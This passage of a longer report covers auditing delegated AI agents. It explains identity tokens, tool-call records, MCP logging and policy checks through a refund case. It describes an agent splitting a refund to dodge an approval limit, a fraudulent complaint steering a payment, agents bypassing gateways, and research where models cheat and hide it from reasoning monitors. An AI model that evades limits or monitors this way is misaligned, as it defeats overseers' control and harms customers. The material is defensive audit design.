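|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maria | Read all complaints; change customer records; refund up to 5,000 euros; approve refunds |
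| 1 | Agent A | Read the 40 complaints; refund up to 500 euros on each |
| 2 | Agent B | Refund up to 500 euros on each of the 40, only to the account on file |

Each set of rights is a subset of the one above it. A refund of 1,200 euros is outside agent B's rights, so the payment service would refuse it even without a copy of P7. It would also refuse a refund to the wrong account, unless the account number on file was wrong. Maria never delegated the power to approve refunds, so agent B could not approve its own request.

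But the rule only guarantees that agent B has no more authority than agent A, so someone still has to choose a sensible first grant. If Maria had carelessly let agent A issue refunds of up to 5,000 euros, agent A could have passed that limit on to agent B unchanged. Every step would satisfy R(k+1) ⊆ R(k), and the 1,200 euros would still go out.

The budgets an agent passes on must also add up to no more than its own budget. Suppose Maria gives agent A a budget of 20,000 euros, and agent A starts two copies of agent B with 20,000 euros each. Neither copy has more authority than agent A, but together they can spend 40,000 euros. Some service has to keep a running total of spending, because a signed token cannot record how often an agent has used it.

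Ordinary OAuth permissions are often too coarse for this. A typical one is a label such as "refunds", with no amount, customer or account. NIST mentions two specifications that would help. Rich Authorization Requests allow much more detailed permissions. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, would carry the details of an authorisation through a chain of calls and help ensure that its scope narrows along the way.

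### A separate credential for the delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller design that builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standard that many websites use to let people log in with an existing account. The design uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and can describe properties such as its capabilities and limits. The third, the delegation token, links the other two and sets out what the user has authorised the agent to do and under what conditions.

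The separation is useful because the parts change at different times. Maria's identity stays the same for years, agent A's description changes with each release, and the delegation might last an afternoon. An auditor could check each part independently, and Maria could withdraw the delegation without closing her account or shutting down agent A for everyone else.

South and colleagues also address instructions given in ordinary language. A colleague could act on "Settle these complaints, but don't be too generous", but a payment service could not enforce it. They propose translating such instructions into structured permissions that ordinary access controls can enforce and an auditor can inspect. This looks better than relying on the model to remember the instruction, since a misleading complaint cannot change a 500-euro limit set in the payment service. But if a model translates "not too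 generous" as 5,000 euros and Maria approves it without checking, the system will enforce a limit she never intended.

### NIST's questions and its ten tenets

In their February 2026 concept paper, which consists largely of questions, Booth and colleagues asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation, and how to tie an agent's identity to that of a person who has to approve something. They listed OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE among the standards they might use in a demonstration, but prescribed none.

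The paper drew more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update, co-author Ryan Galluzzo said at a conference that respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, and that more of them favoured adapting them. In its August post, NIST also leaned towards adapting them and maintained that companies can already issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that work at only one service. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops OpenID Connect, was more cautious. Its threat-modelling group told NIST that people expect fine-grained results from identity infrastructure that is "still maturing in its use and deployment".

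On 27 October NIST followed up with ten principles, in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be brought in as the stakes rise. The tenets also distinguish what an agent may do from what it decides to attempt, and call for a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot change.

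The tenets are meant to work together against threats such as the "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority. If a fraudster writes a complaint that persuades agent B to pay into a new account, agent B is the confused deputy. Correctly identifying agent B would not prevent that payment. According to Biometric Update, stopping such an attack takes a combination of delegation, minimal access, a policy separate from the agent and predictable access decisions.

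NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. This is consistent with the August post, because a company can issue good tokens inside its own systems and still be unable to trace a request that leaves them. A supplier claiming to satisfy all ten tenets today should therefore have to explain how. NIST plans to close the gap through laboratory demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples. In September it outlined a first demonstration in software development and operations, as FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes. That is a fairly easy setting, since one organisation usually controls most of the systems.

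### Where chains break

Token exchange works only if each new agent requests its own token. Agent B might start an agent C to look up account numbers, and the easiest way is to run agent C inside the same program with the same credentials. The authorization server then has no record of agent C, and the log attributes agent C's actions to agent B. Requiring proof of a private key doesn't help, because agent C can also use agent B's key. The company has to either make the software that starts sub-agents request a separate identity for each one, or prevent agents from starting sub-agents.

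NHI Management Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* argues that OAuth's methods suit one party acting for another, but do not fully answer what happens when agent A delegates to agent B, which then calls agent C. This fairly describes practice. The token exchange standard does have a place to record earlier actors, but nothing requires a server to fill it in.

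Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several principals within a single task, so a chain can also have more than one beginning. Suppose the finance department asks agent A to correct some underpaid refunds, and agent A combines those corrections with Maria's complaints to save time. An ordinary token can name only one subject. If it names Maria, the log will attribute finance's corrections to her. To avoid this, agent A would have to keep the requests separate and obtain a token for each, which would be slower.

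Identity is hardest to verify in calls between organisations. Maria's company can verify its own authorization server's signature, but an airline or a bank has no reason to trust that server or to know what "agent B" means. Companies solved this problem for people years ago with shared login standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, an opinion article, points out that no equivalent for agents has yet been adopted, although drafts exist.

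In the dispute that article describes, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, from buying on its site. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself as an agent and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta replied that the credentials go into secure storage that the model never reads. That may well address the worry about theft, but Amazon still cannot distinguish a purchase by Muse from one by the customer. Amazon's own requirement, that agents include a line of text in their web requests, is also weak because any program could copy the line or leave it out.

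NIST's February paper set aside external agents from untrusted sources, so its project did not initially address this problem. NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses as well as business ones. Consumer uses are difficult for a similar reason, because a shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent.

### Measuring how much a company can trace

A company can estimate how well all this works by calculating its attribution completeness, the share of actions for which the records contain a full delegation chain:

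attribution completeness = actions with a full chain ÷ all actions

A full delegation chain lists the principal, every agent in order, and the authority granted at each handoff. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, set a similar standard for what they call decision–action lineage, with one entry for each handoff between agents.

Suppose the 40 complaints lead to 200 tool calls, of which 160 are lookups and 40 are refunds. The records contain full chains for 156 lookups and 24 refunds. Attribution completeness is then 180 ÷ 200, or 90%, overall, but only 24 ÷ 40, or 60%, for refunds. The company should calculate the figure separately for actions that move money or are hard to reverse, because complete records for many harmless lookups can hide incomplete records for these actions.

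Longer chains are less likely to be recorded completely. If a system records each link correctly 95% of the time and failures are independent, it records about 86% of three-link chains completely (0.95³) and about 74% of six-link chains. Real failures are probably not independent, since a badly configured agent will tend to lose the same link every time, which would make the gap easier to find and repair.

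The total number of actions must come from a source other than the agents' own logs, because those logs may omit some actions. If the payment service's ledger shows 42 refunds and the agents logged only 40, the true figure is 24 ÷ 42, or 57%. An agent missing from the records is harder to notice, because a chain from Maria to agent B looks complete even if agent A came between them. The best check is probably to run test tasks with a known chain of agents and see whether the records match it.

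### Identifying the agent can expose the person

Better attribution reduces privacy. Flanagan describes someone who asks an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A browsing history would show only that the person visited some airline websites. A delegation chain that records purpose and limits could reveal the illness, the budget and the job search together. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, different services could combine their records and learn much more.

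This is less of a problem for Maria, who is an employee using her company's systems, although her employer could still use the records to monitor her work. It is a serious problem for people who use personal agents, especially those who rely on them because of a disability and cannot easily opt out.

One reply is that a service often needs less information than it asks for. Flanagan herself notes that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. The service may only need to know that the request comes from an agent, that someone with the right to do so authorised this purchase, and that the authorisation is still valid. An airline needs to know its passenger's name, but not the reason for the trip or the agent's other instructions.

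Another reply is that agents' tokens could use an existing feature of OpenID Connect. It lets a login provider give each service a different identifier for the same person, so that two services cannot match their records by comparing identifiers. The provider would keep the link to the real person and disclose it only for a good reason, such as a fraud investigation.

These replies answer much of the objection, but not all of it. Separate identifiers do not help if the remaining details are distinctive enough. An unusual combination of route, date and medical need, for example, may identify one person without a name. Flanagan also warns that the information that services exchange to trust an agent could let them link a person's activities. The record linking identifiers to people is also very sensitive. If the company that supplies the agent keeps this record, it can see every service its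 customer's agent deals with, even when none of those services can see each other.

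## Execution: what the agent did

Maria's employer now knows that agent B sent the 1,200 euros on her behalf, through agent A. To understand the mistake, it still has to find out what agent B asked the payment service to do, what had happened earlier in the task, and why agent B chose that account. The answers to these questions, 4 to 6, depend on records made while the agents were running.

### What the record of a tool call needs

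For a payment, ten fields are probably enough to reconstruct one call:

| Field | In the refund case | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | Event 212 | Refer to this call and no other |
| Task identifier | Maria's batch of 40 complaints | Find the other events in the same task |
| Preceding event | Agent A's message to agent B | Follow the chain of events even if clocks disagree |
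| Time | 14:02:07 | Check which rules and permissions applied |
| Agent and principal | Agent B, second copy, for Maria | Attribute the call |
| Tool and operation | Payment service, refund | See what kind of action it was |
| Amount | 1,200 euros | Compare it with the limit in P7 |
| Payee | The account number agent B supplied | Compare it with the customer's account |
| Returned result | "Completed", with a payment reference | See whether the money left, and trace it |
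| Recorder | The payment service | Judge how far to rely on the record |

The record of an email would need a recipient and a text instead of an amount and a payee. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a general format with twelve mandatory fields for any kind of event. Most correspond to rows in the table, but the format also requires the version of the agent's software and whether the program wrote the record before or after the action. The format is one company's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force and has no official standing.

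If the record omits the payee, the auditor can still see that agent B asked for a 1,200-euro refund and that P7 required approval. But if the money went to the wrong account, the auditor can't tell whether agent B supplied the wrong account number or the payment service misdirected the refund. The auditor also can't check whether agent B kept to a permission that allowed refunds only to the account on file.

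If the returned result is missing, the record shows only that agent B made a request. The payment may have gone through, the service may have refused it, or the connection may have failed. Two such requests a minute apart could mean one failed attempt and one refund, or two refunds. The service might also have replied that the name and account number did not match, in which case agent B ignored a warning. That would considerably change how the company views the mistake, and nothing else in the record would show it.

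### Retries, refusals, fallbacks and handovers

A log of completed tool calls can be accurate and still mislead readers about the task. Suppose the payment service refuses agent B's request for a 1,200-euro refund because of P7, and agent B then sends three refunds of 400 euros. Each is below the limit, so a list of completed payments shows no violation. The refused request is the only evidence that agent B split the refund to avoid the limit.

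A fallback can explain an error that otherwise looks random. If agent B could not reach the customer database and used last year's spreadsheet instead, the company would quickly understand why the account number was wrong, as long as a record shows the failed lookup and the switch.

When agent B gets no reply to a refund request, it cannot tell whether the payment went through, and it may try again. The record of the second request should identify it as a repeat of the first. Many payment services accept a key that identifies repeated requests, so that they pay only once, and the record should include that key too.

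When agent A hands a task to agent B, the company needs a record of the message as A sent it and as B received it. If the account number was correct when sent but wrong when received, the fault lies in the software between them.

Nian and colleagues find that current traces rarely show retries, fallbacks, approvals or handovers as identifiable phases. They suggest measuring both the share of phases recorded and the amount of activity in the missing ones, because the share alone is 90% for a task with nine of its ten phases recorded, whether the missing phase had one step or a thousand. They acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. One remedy is to record the start and end of every phase. If each customer lookup has a recorded start, end and outcome, the lack of a fallback record is evidence that no fallback happened.

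If a program writes its record only after acting, a crash in between can leave the refund with no record. Sharif's format requires the recorder to log a refusal, or a referral to a person, before anything runs. For systems that are high-risk under the AI Act, it also requires an advance record of every action that changes something outside the agent. An advance record marked "success" means only that the agent had permission to proceed, so the refund needs another record once the payment service has replied.

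Even a complete sequence does not show what each step relied on. Nian and colleagues note that an investigator usually has to infer this. If agent B read the complaint, looked up the customer and then paid, the order doesn't show whether the account number came from the complaint or the database. To know, the company would have to record the contents of both, or have agent B's software record the source of each argument when it builds the call.

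### Separate records from the user, the agent and the service

An agent's own log is a poor basis for investigating it. In the September 2026 version of their draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore have every participant record its own part. The software Maria uses to give instructions records what she asked for and approved. Agents A and B record their actions and the work they hand over, and the payment service records the request it receives. The records go to an auditing service that is separate from all the participants.

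Every request carries a set of identifiers, which the draft calls the audit context, so that the records can be joined later. It includes a trace identifier that stays the same throughout the task, a reference to the preceding event, and the names of the acting agent and its principal. These can travel in the access token or in web request headers. An auditor gathers all the records with one trace identifier and follows the references back from the refund to Maria's request, so no central program has to watch the whole task.

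The draft proposes four types of record:

| Record type | What it captures | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, replies, approvals and refusals, including conversation between agents | Maria's request; agent A's message to agent B |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it takes effect | The refund of 1,200 euros |
| Delegation | Who gave which authority to whom, with what limits | Agent A lets agent B issue refunds until 17:00 |
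| Change of authorization | A permission that someone grants, widens, narrows or withdraws, or that expires | A manager raises agent B's limit to 1,500 euros for ten minutes |

Ordinary logs are most likely to lack the last type of record. If the manager raised the limit at 13:50, the increase expired at 14:00, two minutes before the refund. An auditor who knows only that agent B had a 1,500-euro limit that afternoon would wrongly conclude that the refund was within it. The auditor can work out which permissions were in force at any moment by going through these records in order.

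The draft is a little unclear about how to classify the payment service's record. It describes service records separately but does not include them among the four types. They seem to fit best as action records, which the draft defines as events captured where the action took effect.

Whatever its type, the receiving service's record is valuable because it shows the request as it arrived, without relying on the agent's description. If agent B's record and the payment service's record show the same wrong account, the investigator should look for the error earlier in the task. If agent B's record shows the right account and the service's shows the wrong one, either something changed the request on the way or agent B's record is false.

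The sample action record in the draft names the service and the operation but has no field for arguments or results. A company that copied it would know that agent B called the refund operation, but would have no record of the payee, the amount or the outcome. Kühlewind and Birkholz stress that their field names are placeholders, and they suggest recording a hash of a tool's output, a short code computed from the data, instead of the data itself. The omission may therefore be deliberate, to keep records small and private. Anyone who builds on the draft will still have to decide where to record details such as the payee.

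The design also depends on participants who may not cooperate. Kühlewind and Birkholz say it does not help if a service refuses to record what it received, or if the operators of all the parts collude. If one company runs the agents, the payment gateway and the audit store, trusting any of the three sets of records means trusting that company. The draft lets each agent keep its own store, and acknowledges that this places more trust in whoever runs the agent.

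### What the Model Context Protocol records

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) carries most of what an auditor would want to know about a tool call. The agent's software (the client) sends the tool's name and arguments to the tool's software (the server), which returns the result. But Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, criticises MCP for having no built-in standards for tracing and logging, while crediting it with better access controls.

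Developers could easily mistake MCP's logging feature for an audit trail. It lets a server send messages to the client, and according to Model Context Protocol, each message has a severity level, an optional name and whatever data the developer chooses. These messages are useful for finding faults, but they don't have to include the payee, the result or the agent's identity.

The protocol's July 2026 version is retiring even this logging feature. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of that version, directs developers to a program's ordinary error output or to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces. The feature will continue to work in every version published within a year. Under the new version, a client receives log messages only for requests in which it asks for them, according to Model Context Protocol's *Logging*, the documentation for one official software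 kit.

The July version also removes the session identifier that clients used to repeat in every request, so anyone who grouped an agent's calls by session needs another method. They can use traces instead, because the announcement fixes the names of the fields in which a request can carry a trace identifier. A trace can then follow a request from the agent's application through the MCP server to whatever the server calls next. Duraphe's criticism therefore seems a little too strong on tracing, though it is fair on logging. A trace identifier shows which events belong together, but not who authorised them, and Kühlewind and Birkholz say existing tracing conventions need extra fields for identity, delegation and authorisation.

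Retries also become harder to recognize in the log. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the client to resend a request under a new identifier if the connection breaks before the reply arrives. Two entries for the same refund would then have different identifiers, so the company has to record the link between them itself.

Web requests to an MCP server must now include the method and the tool's name in their headers. This lets a gateway, a program through which the company routes its agents' calls, identify the tool without opening the message. But a gateway that logs only the headers would miss the payee and the amount, which are in the body. A company that wants an audit trail should record the full call and reply at the gateway or the server. It should also check its OpenTelemetry settings, because many tracing systems save money by keeping only a sample of events,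 which might leave out the refund.

### Measuring coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues define two measures that show how complete such records are. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the records at all. Record fidelity is the share of required fields that survive, averaged over the actions that do appear:

action coverage = recorded relevant actions ÷ all relevant actions

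record fidelity = average over recorded actions of (required fields present ÷ required fields)

Suppose the agents took 50 relevant actions, the records contain 45 of them, and each of those records has eight of the ten fields in the table above. Action coverage is 45 ÷ 50, or 90%, and record fidelity is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. The records contain 360 of the 500 fields the company needed, or 72%.

These figures can overstate the quality of the records. If the two missing fields are always the payee and the returned result, fidelity is still 80%, although the auditor can't reconstruct any refund. The average can also hide large differences between records. For example, 35 complete records and ten with only one field each give 80%. For payments, it would be better to name the fields that must never be missing and count the records that have all of them. Nian and colleagues don't say what score is good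 enough, and admit they have no evidence on how to set the thresholds.

As with attribution completeness, the total of 50 must come from somewhere other than the agents' own log, or the company would calculate 45 ÷ 45 and report perfect coverage. The service records in Kühlewind and Birkholz's design would be a good source. Actions inside the agent's own environment, such as reading a local file, are harder to count because no outside system records them. The company may have to record them through the operating system or accept that it can't calculate their coverage.

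Someone also has to decide in advance which actions are relevant. A company can easily raise its score by leaving out lookups, but it will then have no record of where the wrong account number came from.

### Why the agent acted

The records can contain several kinds of explanation for why agent B chose that account. The most reliable is usually the stated goal, meaning what Maria asked for and what agent A told agent B to do. Both were sent as messages, so an auditor can establish their content without any theory of how the model works.

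Some agents also write a plan before they begin. Agent B's plan might be to read each complaint, look up the customer's account and send the refund. If the tool calls include no lookup, the auditor knows that agent B departed from its plan. The plan doesn't explain why agent B skipped the lookup, but the auditor now knows which step to investigate.

The third kind is the model's written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer or act. Agent B might have written, "The customer says her account has changed, so I will use the new number." This may not be why the agent made the payment, though an investigator would naturally read it that way. A model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice, or leave out the factor that decided it.

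Experiments show that this happens often. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Nobody should apply these percentages to agent B, because paying a refund is very different from answering a quiz and companies now use newer models. But the results do show that an auditor can't assume an influence was absent just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

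Written reasoning can still help reveal an agent's misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model monitor another that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, compared with 60% when it could see only the actions. But when the researchers penalized the agent for suspicious reasoning during training, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A company that rewards agents for tidy explanations could therefore end up with worse evidence.

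These findings conflict less than they seem to, because it matters whether the model needs the written reasoning to do the task. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues make this distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). A model can follow a hint without writing about it, but it may be unable to carry out a complicated scheme without working through it in text. Copying an account number from a complaint takes almost no reasoning, so agent B's written explanation is weak evidence about the payee. It would probably be better evidence about a plan to split a large refund into several small ones over a week.

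Some frameworks call for reasoning records anyway. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) recommends that organisations keep decision journals recording the context, reasoning, policy conditions, input sources and resulting action. The paper illustrates this with an email agent but does not test whether the recorded reasoning is accurate. One entry in the example suggests a good practice. A model judges whether an email is ready for approval, and its stated reason cites a logged event with the exact time. An auditor can look up the event to confirm that the stated basis existed, though not that it drove the model's judgment.

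The case for requiring recorded reasoning is that it gives investigators leads they might not find otherwise. If agent B wrote that the customer's account had changed, within minutes an investigator will be checking the complaint for a false account number. The recorded reasoning costs little to store, and the company can't recreate it later because a second run of the model may produce different text.

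Recording an agent's reasoning has practical drawbacks. The text is long and often full of personal details, and the supplier may not reveal it. Kühlewind and Birkholz include reasoning in their records only "where exposed by the model". The more serious worry is that a manager or a court may treat a fluent explanation as a confession or an excuse. A legal duty to record reasons could also encourage suppliers to train models to produce acceptable ones.

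It seems right to keep the reasoning behind consequential actions when available, label it as the model's output, and never let it replace the instructions, inputs and results. The six cyber security agencies' advice to check stated intentions against behaviour supports this.

A company can also test a suspected cause by rerunning agent B on the same complaint, with and without the new account number, while the payment service is disconnected. If agent B uses the wrong account in 19 of 20 runs with the number and in none without it, the complaint very probably caused the error, regardless of agent B's stated reasoning. This test requires the original inputs, model version and settings, which is another reason to record them. The company can't run the test if the supplier has withdrawn the model.

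### What can be recovered when the logs are missing

Investigators sometimes have only the text that a group of agents produced, because someone copied it into a report or the agents belonged to different companies. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called implicit execution tracing for identifying which agent wrote which part. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its model's probabilities of choosing each token (a word or part of a word). Readers don't notice the shift, but an auditor who holds the keys can detect it. The auditor's software scores short stretches of text against each key and looks for where the best match changes from one agent to another.

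In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models given only the text stayed below 33%, while existing text-marking methods came much closer, at roughly 74% to 84%. The method also recovered fairly accurately the order in which agents' contributions appear in the final text. Messages that the agents exchanged with each other may leave no trace in that text.

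Finding the agent that caused a failure is much harder. The researchers tested three automated methods on transcripts of failed tasks for which people had already identified the agent responsible. The methods picked the right agent in 35% to 54% of cases when the transcripts included agents' names, 0% to 4.17% without names, and 21.5% to 24.5% with names recovered by implicit execution tracing. The gain from recovering names looks large partly because a transcript without names gives the methods almost nothing to choose from. A random guess in a team of four would be right 25% of the time. This evidence is too weak to justify disciplining an employee or suing a supplier.

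The method also has to be in place before anything goes wrong, and every agent must cooperate. Heavy rewriting of the text weakens the signal, and the researchers did not test the method against someone trying to remove or forge the signal. For the refund, the method might show which agent wrote the customer's confirmation email, but it could not show which one sent the money, because a payment request is mostly numbers and names that the agent can't freely vary.

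Sometimes the log exists but lacks certain values. *TraceCompiler* (2026) works with records from AppWorld, a simulated set of applications for testing agents, where the logs hide access tokens. Its software identifies dependencies by finding values that one step returns and a later step uses, so it can't trace hidden values. Because the simulator gives the same responses each time, the researchers could replay the calls and recover the tokens. But they had to choose a rule for filling each hidden slot, and they concede that this rule partly determined the links they found. All 563 links involved login tokens, so the experiment provides no evidence about identifiers such as account numbers.

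A company can't replay a real refund without paying it again, and its customer database will have changed since the first refund. If Maria's employer is missing a log, the best substitutes are records that other parties made at the time, such as the bank's statement or the customer's copy of the complaint.

### Personal data in the logs

The obvious objection to recording more is that these logs collect too much personal data. The records of 40 complaints could contain account numbers, addresses, angry remarks about staff, and perhaps an illness that a customer mentioned to explain a late return. Agent B's reasoning may repeat all of it. An attacker who steals the log gets a better summary of these customers than the company's own database provides. Nian and colleagues accept that full records can conflict with the data protection principle of collecting no more than necessary, and do not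 claim to have resolved this conflict.

One answer is to store the facts of an action separately from its content. The tool, the time, the amount and the outcome reveal relatively little and can stay in the main log. The complaint text and the reasoning can go into an encrypted store that few people can open, and be deleted sooner. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly recommend keeping a hash of a conversation in the shared record and the text elsewhere. If a tool's output has to be in the record, they want the option to encrypt it so that only a particular auditor can read it.

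A hash in the log lets an auditor check a document that the log doesn't store. If the customer produces a copy of the complaint, the auditor can compute its hash and compare it with the logged one. Sharif's format keeps hashes of inputs and outputs instead of raw personal data. When someone has a right to have data erased, the format replaces the record's content with a marker that leaves the rest of the log intact.

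A hash can verify a surviving copy of a text, but it can't restore the text once every copy has been deleted. Hashing also protects short, predictable data poorly. Anyone with a list of the company's customer accounts could hash every number on it and see which one matches the payee, so the company should mix in a secret value before computing the hash. A single hash of the whole complaint also hides the fact that the account number in it appears in the refund. To keep that link, the company would have to hash the account number separately, using the same secret value in both records.

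Deletion can also make an error impossible to trace. If the company erases complaint texts after 30 days and the customer notices the missing refund on day 60, nobody may ever find out whether the complaint contained the wrong number. The company could keep complaint texts for as long as customers have to dispute a payment, and keep the few that are in dispute until they are settled. That means holding some customers' private remarks for months in case one of them is needed. This seems justified for payments but probably not for an agent that only sorts incoming mail, where the company should record much less.

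## Policy: whether the action was allowed

The records now show what agent B asked the payment service to do. Whether agent B was allowed to do it depends on its permissions that afternoon and on rule P7, which requires a person to approve any refund above 500 euros. To answer questions 7 and 8, Maria's employer has to find out which version of P7 applied at 14:02 and whether the refund complied with it. Both are easiest to settle just before the money leaves, at an enforcement point, where software checks a proposed action against the rules.

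### From proposed action to stored decision

Suppose the company routes all its agents' payments through a gateway. The check could then go like this:

1. Agent B proposes a refund of 1,200 euros, and the gateway holds the request.
2. The gateway describes the request to a policy engine, the program that evaluates the rules. In the design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), the description covers the agent, the user, the tool, the arguments and details of the session. P7 depends on the amount, so the tool's name alone would not be enough.
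3. The engine looks up agent B's current permissions, the current version of P7, and any approval on record for this payment.
4. The engine returns one of three results: allow, deny, or ask a person.
5. The gateway stores the result with the request, the permissions and the version of the rule. It then forwards the request, refuses it, or waits for an answer.

Step 3 looks up both permissions and rules because they can give different results. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) uses refunds as an example. An agent may have permission to issue refunds up to some amount, but a particular refund may still need a manager's approval or the customer's consent, or fall in a period when the company has suspended refunds. The paper's design checks the agent's permissions, the owner's rules and the rules of the service that will carry out the action, then applies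 the strictest result.

If agent B is permitted to refund up to 1,500 euros, the payment is within its limit but P7 requires a person's approval, so the result is "ask". If its limit is 500 euros, the result is "deny", and a manager's approval under P7 can't change that unless someone first widens the permission.

A permission can also expire while agent B waits for a manager, so the engine should check it again when the manager answers. The gateway should then release exactly the request that the manager approved. Otherwise agent B could get approval for one account number and send the money to another.

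The company also has to decide what happens when the policy engine is down. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that the system should block every action if regulation requires the checks. Blocking is clearly right for refunds, since a customer can wait an hour, but less clearly right for an agent that shuts off a leaking valve, where it could do more harm than allowing the action unchecked.

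### Where to put the check

Many companies write their rules into the agent's instructions. This probably makes violations rarer, but a model can still fail to follow them. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore don't count a prompt as an enforcement point in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They add that a prompt leaves no evidence that anyone or anything made a decision about the action.

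Their review compares six places for a real check:

| Place | What it can see of the refund | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | The proposed tool, amount and payee | The agent may reach the tool by another route |
| In the software that runs the agents | The task, earlier steps and agent A's handover | It works only with that software |
| In a wrapper around the payment tool | The amount and payee | It misses side effects inside the tool |
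| At the gateway or tool server | The request and the details in the agent's token | It may not know what task the refund belongs to |
| In the operating system | Files, programs and network connections | It can't tell a proper refund from an improper one |
| In the payment service | The final request | It often sees only whose credential the agent used |

A check near the model can use more information about the task, but it is easier to bypass than one near the payment. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining several checks. The payment service or the gateway seems the best place to check P7, because the rule depends only on an amount and an approval. A rule that agent B may refund only the customers in Maria's batch depends on information about the task, so the software that runs the agents would have to check the rule or pass that information on.

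Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent able to write and run code may call a service directly, which would bypass the policy check. The company can prevent this by having the payment service accept refund requests only through the gateway, as long as the gateway passes on the agent's identity.

### Which version of the rule applied

Suppose that a week after the refund, the company raises the limit in P7 to 1,500 euros. An investigator who opens the current handbook would conclude that a refund of 1,200 euros never needed approval. The company therefore has to keep the old text and a record of when it took effect and when it stopped applying.

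The decision record should also name the version of the rules, because the time of the decision may not be enough to identify it. If the company updates two gateways five minutes apart, they apply different limits in between. A version number is useless if someone has overwritten the file it refers to, so Kaul and colleagues include both the version number and a hash of the owner's rules in the decision record. An auditor can then fetch the archived rules, use the hash to confirm that they are the right ones, and run the decision again.

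Rerunning the policy check works only if the same inputs always give the same result. Kaptein and colleagues require this of every rule, since otherwise nobody could verify the log. The inputs can include information that has since changed. A refund in Swiss francs might be worth 498 euros at one exchange rate and 503 at another, so the company has to store the rate it used. It also has to store the list of people who could approve refunds that day, if the engine consulted one.

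Kaptein and colleagues recommend introducing a new rule in a trial mode that records violations without blocking anything. This is sensible, since a badly written rule could stop all refunds. But the log should show that the rule was in trial mode, or an investigator will find a recorded violation followed by a completed payment and suspect that someone bypassed the gateway.

Even a perfect replay shows only that the engine applied the rule as programmed. If a developer typed 5,000 instead of 500, the engine would allow the refund every time, and the refund would still break P7. The auditor should compare the code with the text the company adopted.

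### Complied, violated or undecidable

When an auditor checks a past action against a rule, Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the record lacks the information to decide. They prove a simple proposition about the third verdict.

Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires. Let S be the set of steps whose records could help to decide the rule, such as the payment and any approval, and assume that there is at least one such step. Let R(s) be the fields that an auditor can recover about step s. The proposition states:

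If some field in F is missing from R(s) for every step s in S, the rule is undecidable.

The proof follows almost directly from the paper's definition of a decidable rule. A rule is decidable only if the fields recovered across all the steps include everything in F. If a field in F is missing from every step, it is missing from the combined set, so the rule is not decidable.

P7 requires two fields, the amount and the approval. The verdict on the refund depends on what the records contain:

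| Amount | Approval | Verdict on P7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 euros | No record has a field for it | Undecidable |
| 1,200 euros | A manager approved this payment at 13:58 | Complied |
| 1,200 euros | "None", and the system fills in this field for every payment | Violated |
| 1,200 euros | Blank, and nobody knows whether the system always fills it in | Undecidable |

The last row shows that the system needs the field and also has to write "none" in it when nobody approved a payment. Otherwise, a reader can't tell a missing approval from a missing record.

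The definition is too strict in one respect. A 300-euro refund would comply with P7 because it needs no approval, but read literally, the definition makes the case undecidable when the approval field is missing. It would be better to require that field only for amounts above 500 euros. This change doesn't affect the 1,200-euro refund.

An entry in an approval system separate from the payment log is enough if the auditor can link it to this payment, because the proposition covers every step that could help.

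The proposition is most useful before the agents start work. The company can list the fields that each rule needs and compare them with the format of its logs, without waiting for anything to go wrong. Nian and colleagues also suggest measuring the share of rules that the records can decide:

decidability rate = decidable rules ÷ all rules

If the company has ten rules for its agents and the logs are enough to check compliance with eight, the rate is 80%. As with the earlier measures, the average can mislead, since P7 might be one of the other two. They also measure the delay between a violation and when it can be detected from the records. If the approval system sends its records to the auditors at 02:00 each night, a violation that occurs at 14:02 can't be detected from those records for almost 12 hours.

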